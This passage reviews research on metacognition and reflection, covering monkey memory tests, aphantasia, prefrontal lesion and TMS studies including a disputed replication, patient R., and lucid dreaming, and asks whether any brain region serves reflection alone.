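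Hampton concluded that the monkeys knew when they remembered. Peter Carruthers offers a simpler, first-order explanation, in which the animal doesn't represent its own mental state. A strong memory could make the test attractive, and a weak or absent one could make it unattractive or produce anxiety. The monkey would then choose whichever option felt better, without thinking that it had forgotten. This could also explain the behavior of toddlers and of infants who search longer after a correct choice.

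Nicholson and colleagues, who include Carruthers, tested this idea with a task that other researchers had used with monkeys. After judging the patches, people bet on their answer by choosing a high-risk or low-risk symbol. The payoffs were the same as when they said whether they were confident. Judging other people's states of mind at the same time did not make their bets significantly less accurate. Average meta-*d*′ was 1.38 without this second task and 1.33 with it. The second task had lowered meta-*d*′ for explicit confidence judgments by about a third.

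The researchers also compared 25 children and adolescents with autism, who often struggle to work out what others are thinking, with 25 others of similar age and IQ. Those with autism did worse at explicit judgments of confidence but about as well at betting, although the difference between the two tasks was only just significant.

Nicholson and colleagues suggest that people base their bets partly on how easy the judgment felt. Easy judgments put people in a slightly better mood, which makes risks look more attractive. They distinguish ease of processing from awareness that processing is easy. They describe the result as a proof of concept, since people and monkeys can solve the same problem in different ways.

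If the first-order explanation is right, monkeys and infants have short-term memory, attend to its contents, and act on how strong their memories are, without reflecting. Memory and attention would then not be enough for meta-consciousness. If Hampton is right, reflection needs less conceptual sophistication than Flavell's results suggest. Either way, children act on the state of their memory years before they can say much about their own thoughts. This is easiest to explain if reporting thoughts requires something they learn later.

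### Remembering without re-experiencing

"Replay" suggests that people have an experience again when they look back at it. People with aphantasia, who can't voluntarily form visual images, are a good test of this idea. In 2021 Rebecca Keogh, Marcus Wicken and Joel Pearson found that people with aphantasia could hold as much in visual working memory as other people, but described using different strategies. Most people remember vertical and horizontal lines better than slanted ones, perhaps because they use the visual system to do so. The people with aphantasia did not show this pattern clearly.

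Even people with ordinary imagery differ in how they do visual memory tasks. In *What Individuals Experience During Visuo-Spatial Working Memory Task Performance* (2022), Oblak, Slana Ozimič and colleagues interrupted 31 people at unpredictable points while they remembered colours, positions or orientations, and interviewed them in detail about the trial they had just finished. People described strategies and judgments about how they were doing, but also moods and bodily feelings that were harder to detect. Passing a visual memory test therefore does not show that someone replayed a visual experience.

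People with aphantasia can say what they have just seen, and many can explain that they know what an object looks like without picturing it. So a record of an experience may be enough for someone to report it. A replay theorist can accept this by treating replay as renewed access to information rather than as having the experience again. But the theory would then explain less about cases in which people seem to notice how an experience feels.

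However, this evidence has a gap, because aphantasia is mainly a difficulty with calling up images at will. The brief visual trace that remains just after a picture disappears may be normal in people with aphantasia. They might still re-experience what they saw a second ago, even if they can't picture it a minute later.

In 2018 Christianne Jacobs, Samuel Schwarzkopf and Juha Silvanto tested a woman with aphantasia, who lacks mental imagery, on a task designed to require it. She was as accurate as other people but had little insight into how well she was doing. If larger studies found the same thing, it would suggest that people can answer from a bare record but need something closer to re-experience to judge their answers. Because the study tested only one woman with aphantasia, the result could also be peculiar to her, or she may have had little confidence in any task that asked her to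 imagine something.

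## Does any part of the brain serve reflection alone?

None of the patients described so far clearly lost reflection and nothing else. If reflection has its own mechanism in one part of the brain, some injury should remove reflection alone.

A brain region would have to meet three conditions to count as a separate layer. Damage to it must make people worse at reflecting on a task but no worse at the task itself, because people who see badly also have less to base their confidence on. The damage must spare attention and short-term memory, or a replay theorist could attribute the loss to those. The damage should also impair every kind of reflection. Nearly all the research measures reflection with confidence ratings, so even a region that met these conditions might have little to do with noticing an experience.

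### The front of the prefrontal cortex

The leading candidate is the anterior prefrontal cortex, which lies just behind the forehead. Fleming et al. (2010), in *Relating Introspective Accuracy to Individual Differences in Brain Structure*, scanned 32 healthy people who, in a separate task, judged which of two displays contained a higher-contrast patch and rated their confidence. The researchers adjusted the contrast throughout so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. People still varied widely in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, with scores from 0.55 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

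People with higher metacognition scores had more grey matter in the right anterior prefrontal cortex. Grey matter there was not clearly related to how well they saw the patches (*r* = 0.15) or how confident they were overall (*r* = −0.02). At its strongest point, the link with metacognition had a *t* value of 4.8, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.7 in a sample this size. The true correlation is probably lower, because the strongest point in a search of the whole brain tends to be one where chance has exaggerated the effect.

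Studies of patients have found mixed evidence for the link. According to *Metacognitive sensitivity and symptoms of mental disorder*, people with substance use disorder who had less grey matter in this region also had poorer metacognition, but a study of psychosis found no association between metacognition and prefrontal grey matter.

Studies of brain damage give better evidence on this question than correlations do. *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* (Fleming, Ryu and colleagues, 2014) compared seven people who had lost part of the anterior prefrontal cortex in surgery for tumours or epilepsy with 11 people who had had similar surgery on a temporal lobe and 19 healthy people. In one task, participants judged which of two circles contained more dots. In the other, they studied 50 words, then picked the studied word from each of a series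 of pairs. They rated their confidence after every answer.

| | Anterior prefrontal damage | Temporal damage | No damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots: correct answers | 66% | 66% | 65% |
| Dots: meta-*d*′/*d*′ | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Words: meta-*d*′/*d*′ | 1.04 | 0.92 | 1.09 |
| Working-memory score (the population average is 100) | 95 | 103 | 107 |

The patients with prefrontal damage judged the dots as accurately as the healthy and temporal groups and were about as confident on average, but their confidence was much less closely related to whether they were right. The standardised difference in this relationship was about 1.4 compared with the healthy group and 1.0 compared with the temporal group, although the second difference was only borderline significant.

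This is the closest anyone has come to the pattern that a separate layer predicts. The groups' working-memory scores differed by 11 points, which was not statistically significant, but with only seven patients the difference could easily be real. The tests also used spoken numbers, so they don't show whether the patients could hold a visual trace. If they couldn't, they would have had trouble looking back at the dots, which vanished after 0.7 seconds, but not at words they had stored in long-term memory. The replay view could then explain both results.

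The normal scores for words count against the idea of one general layer. The damaged region may monitor only perception, or judging dots may be harder. Fleming and colleagues also warn that the damage extended into other parts of the prefrontal cortex. Frontal damage can also affect monkeys' judgments about memory. Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019) found in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* that these judgments depended on the upper part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which lies further back, but not on the orbitofrontal cortex above the eyes.

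### Disrupting a healthy brain

After surgery, the rest of the brain may adapt to the loss. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) avoids this problem by briefly disrupting part of a healthy brain with magnetic pulses. *Distinguishing the Role of Dorsolateral and Anterior PFC in Visual Metacognition* (Shekhar, 2021) describes in full a TMS study that Medha Shekhar and Dobromir Rahnev published in 2018. The 18 people in the analysis judged the tilt of a faint striped patch and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. On every trial they received three pulses, a quarter to half a second after the patch appeared. The pulses went to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the anterior prefrontal cortex or, for comparison, a region that handles touch.

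Pulses to the dorsolateral site lowered confidence by 0.09 points, a standardised effect of about 0.75, but did not make it less informative. Pulses to the anterior site had no overall effect on either measure. The researchers also split each block of 40 trials in half. The meta-*d*′/*d*′ ratio was 0.22 higher in the second half than in the first with anterior stimulation, and slightly lower with stimulation of the touch region. The standardised difference between these two changes was about 0.57.

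Disrupting the anterior region therefore seemed to improve people's judgments of themselves, whereas surgery on it had made them worse. Shekhar suggests that the dorsolateral cortex reads out the strength of the sensory signal, and the anterior cortex combines it with other considerations, such as how confident the person was on earlier trials. The accompanying model treats these considerations as noise, and stimulation improves metacognition by reducing that noise. Reproducing the result required cutting the noise from 0.75 to 0.10, on a scale where perceptual noise is 1.

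This explanation is possible, but the model could just as easily explain the opposite result if stimulation were assumed to add noise. The improvement also appeared in only half of the trials, after the main test had found no effect. This result is not good evidence that reflection happens in the anterior region, though two earlier studies also found better metacognition after stimulation there.

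Stimulation can also impair confidence judgments without affecting anything that resembles reflection. Fleming, Maniscalco and colleagues (2015), in *Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence*, stimulated the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements. When they targeted the movement for the answer a person had not chosen, the person became less confident in correct answers but saw just as well. The premotor cortex probably provides one of the clues that people use to judge their answers, rather than serving as a layer of self-awareness.

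### A result that others could not repeat

In the best-known and most disputed stimulation experiment, Elisabeth Rounis and colleagues in 2010 showed 20 people a square and a diamond and asked which was on the left and whether they had seen the shapes clearly. Rating visibility is closer to noticing an experience than rating confidence is. The researchers then applied rapid bursts of TMS to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex for 20 seconds on each side, which may suppress activity for up to 20 minutes. People identified the shapes as accurately as before, but their visibility ratings distinguished correct from incorrect answers less well. Meta-*d*′ minus *d*′ fell by about 0.4 more than after sham stimulation.

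Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017), in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, tried to repeat this with 90 people in five groups. They asked about confidence rather than visibility, and stimulated the top of the head in the control group instead of using a sham. They analysed data from 53 people and found almost no difference between the 12 who received dorsolateral stimulation and the 12 controls. In a second experiment, 17 of 27 people had usable data. Three of them got worse by at least as much as Rounis had found, and four improved by that much.

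The two teams then argued about the people whom Bor and colleagues had excluded. Most had given one kind of response less than 5% or more than 95% of the time. The calculation of meta-*d*′ becomes unstable near these extremes because it converts percentages into *z*-scores. A rise from 50% to 55% changes the *z*-score by 0.13, but a rise from 94% to 99% changes it by 0.77. The same rule would have left only 7 of Rounis's 20 participants. When Bor and colleagues put the excluded people back, they did find a significant difference (a standardised effect of 0.62), but mainly because the control group had improved.

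Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters replied in *On a ‘failed’ attempt to manipulate visual metacognition with transcranial magnetic stimulation* (2018) with simulations of the first experiment. Maniscalco had also worked on the original study. In the simulations, false positives occurred about 5% of the time whether or not people were excluded. Even if the effect was real, the experiment had only a 30% chance of detecting it without exclusions and a 41% chance with them.

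They then calculated how often a result would be significant before exclusions and not afterwards, as in the real experiment. This happened in 8.9% of simulations with a real effect and 2.9% of those without one. If the two possibilities were equally likely to begin with, the probability that the effect is real is now

0.089 / (0.089 + 0.029) ≈ 75%

The simulations show that the replication was too small to settle the question, but the 75% is less convincing, because the calculation considers only whether each result was significant, not how large it was, and leaves out the second experiment. Bor, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *Response to Ruby et al*, add that the difference disappeared when they calculated meta-*d*′ in either of two other ways. The difference had also been significant only on a test for effects in the predicted direction, and would have failed the stricter test used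 in the simulations.

Martin, Lane and Hsu (2022) tried again in *DLPFC-PPC-cTBS Effects on Metacognitive Awareness*, testing each person at three sites on different days. They used the original shapes and illusory ones, which people see when notched discs mark the corners of a shape that isn't there.

| Experiment | People compared | Effect of dorsolateral stimulation on metacognition |
|---|---|---|
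| Rounis and colleagues | 20 | Worse |
| Bor and colleagues, first experiment | 24 | No clear effect (standardised effect 0.09, in the wrong direction) |
| Martin and colleagues, real shapes | 21 | No clear effect (0.22, in the wrong direction) |
| Martin and colleagues, illusory shapes | 20 | Worse (0.42) |

The result for illusory shapes is weak. The data were only about twice as likely if there was an effect as if there was none, even after the researchers removed one unusual participant. Martin and colleagues think it more plausible that this kind of stimulation doesn't disrupt metacognition. But they stimulated the dorsolateral site at about half the strength they used elsewhere, because it is closer to the skull, so they may have missed an effect.

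The original experiment was small too. In Ruby and colleagues' simulations, a study of its size had a 31% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it reported. When studies are this unlikely to detect an effect, those that do tend to exaggerate it. If dorsolateral stimulation impairs metacognition at all, it probably does so by less than Rounis found.

### One ability or several?

A brain region can serve reflection in general only if judging a memory, a perception and an answer one hasn't yet given have something in common. People who judge their own performance accurately on one task often do so on others. In 2020 Audrey Mazancieux and colleagues found this pattern in 181 people who did four kinds of memory and perception tasks, though some smaller studies have found no such relationship. The consistency could also have other causes, such as how carefully people use a rating scale.

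Brain imaging suggests that reflection uses both general processes and ones specific to the type of judgment. *Thinking about thinking* combined 47 imaging studies of judgments about one's own performance. A 2026 review, *The neurological implications of metacognition*, says it found consistent activity in the medial and lateral prefrontal cortex, but stresses that the regions vary with the type of judgment. Fleming and Dolan (2012) had already suggested in *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* that lateral regions help people judge an answer they have given, while medial regions may help them predict how they will do.

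*Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex* (2018) compared confidence in memory and perception using closely matched tasks. Activity patterns in the anterior prefrontal cortex predicted people's confidence but differed between the two tasks. Midline regions at the front and back of the brain carried a more general signal. So the anterior prefrontal cortex, the strongest candidate for a separate layer, seems to handle confidence in memory and perception differently, and the general signal is spread over a wide network.

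People's level of confidence and the accuracy of that confidence may also depend on different processes. In the second study in *Prior Expectations Bias Confidence Judgments Through Parietal Alpha‐Band Modulation*, 44 people received TMS to the right parietal cortex and another 44 received sham stimulation. The real stimulation reduced the influence of expectations on confidence but did not change how well confidence tracked accuracy.

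Many of the regions that researchers associate with metacognition also have other functions. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex helps people hold and rearrange information in working memory, and Bor and colleagues mention a study in which stimulating it impaired performance on a working-memory task. Researchers have also linked the anterior prefrontal cortex to abstract reasoning, complex decisions and the control of attention. In Christoff's study, it was more active when students were *unaware* that their minds were wandering.

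*Overlapping and unique neural circuits are activated during perceptual decision making* directly compared making a decision with rating confidence and found that the two activated some of the same brain regions and some different ones. Parts of the medial prefrontal and parietal cortex were more active during the decision in one experiment, but not in the other.

### A man who kept his self-awareness

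The strongest evidence against some other candidates comes from a man known as R., whom Carissa Philippi and colleagues described in 2012. A brain infection about three decades earlier had destroyed most of his insula, anterior cingulate cortex and medial prefrontal cortex on both sides. Some researchers had proposed that self-awareness depends on these regions. The infection had also damaged his medial temporal lobes and left him with severe amnesia.

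R. still recognised himself, knew which actions were his own and had a stable idea of his personality. Philippi and colleagues concluded that his ability to introspect was also largely intact. They suggested that self-awareness depends on interactions among several networks, including some in the brainstem and towards the back of the brain.

The tests of introspection matter most here, because recognising oneself in a mirror is not the same as noticing an experience. R.'s brain had many years to reorganise, but if the medial prefrontal cortex were the only place where people could represent their own experiences, he should not have been able to introspect at all. His case does not rule out a separate layer of awareness in the lateral or anterior prefrontal cortex, where the damage was less extensive.

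### Reflection that returns during sleep

Dreamers seldom reflect on their experiences, but lucid dreamers know that they are dreaming. In the laboratory, they can signal this by moving their eyes in a pattern agreed beforehand. Comparing lucid with ordinary dreams might therefore show what additional brain activity occurs when people begin to reflect.

The first studies found increased activity at the front of the brain during lucid dreaming. In 2009 Ursula Voss and colleagues recorded brain activity in three people during lucid dreams and found stronger frontal activity at around 40 cycles a second. In 2012 Martin Dresler and colleagues reported brain scans of lucid dreaming, but their comparison relied on two dreams by one person. They found increased activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex, including the anterior part, and in parietal regions and the precuneus, which lies on the midline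 towards the back of the brain.

Studies of people who often have lucid dreams are larger, but their results conflict. In 2015 Elisa Filevich and colleagues divided about 60 people by how lucid they said their dreams were, and found that the more lucid group had more grey matter in the anterior prefrontal cortex. In 2018 Benjamin Baird and colleagues compared 14 frequent lucid dreamers with 14 other people and found no difference in brain structure, though the lucid dreamers had stronger connections between the anterior prefrontal cortex and temporal and parietal areas. A study this small could easily miss a difference in structure.

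Another problem with the electrical recordings is that small eye movements produce signals at the front of the head that resemble fast brain activity, and lucid dreamers move their eyes deliberately. In 2025 Çağatay Demirel and colleagues combined recordings from several laboratories and removed these signals as far as they could. The clearest remaining difference was that lucid dreamers had weaker activity in the beta range, roughly 12 to 30 cycles a second, in central and parietal regions on the right rather than at the front.

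Lucid dreaming would not isolate reflection even in a much larger study. To give the signal, the dreamer has to remember an instruction from before they fell asleep, keep a plan in mind and control their eyes. Memory, attention and reflection may return together, and any of them could account for a difference in brain activity.

### What a location can and cannot show

Even finding a region that met every condition would not refute the replay view, because the region might hold only a copy of recent experience. Damage to that copy would impair looking back on the experience while leaving perception and other kinds of memory intact. In the simple model that Shekhar describes, for example, a copy of the sensory signal passes to a second level, which adds noise and turns the result into a confidence rating. That second level could be in a different part of the brain and still not represent an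 experience *as* an experience.

Finding no brain region that serves reflection alone would not refute the separate-layer view, which requires a further state but not a separate region for it. The same neurons could hold a remembered colour in one pattern of activity and the thought "I saw that colour" in another. A scanner that averages over many thousands of neurons might show the same region active both times.

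Researchers also tend to interpret brain activity in terms of their own theories, a problem that Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues (2025) call "conceptual bleed" in *Methodological issues in consciousness research*. For example, a higher-order theorist may see a higher-order thought in activity that a replay theorist could attribute to classifying a memory.

It is more useful to ask what information a region contains. A large test of global workspace theory and integrated information theory, published in 2025, is somewhat relevant to this question. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026) reports that in that test, the 256 participants' prefrontal cortex responded strongly when a picture appeared but did not show the burst of activity that global workspace theory predicted when the picture disappeared. Other regions did respond to the disappearance,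 so the recordings could detect such a response.

If the prefrontal cortex continuously represented what people see, it should have registered the picture's disappearance. The result therefore counts against higher-order theories in which this region supplies the visual content of experience, but less against those in which it only makes content held elsewhere conscious. It also makes it harder to place Fleming's awareness state there, since a change from "present" to "absent" should revise that state about as much as the reverse. But the participants were looking at pictures, not reflecting on what it was like to see them, so the result provides little evidence about where in the brain people notice an experience.
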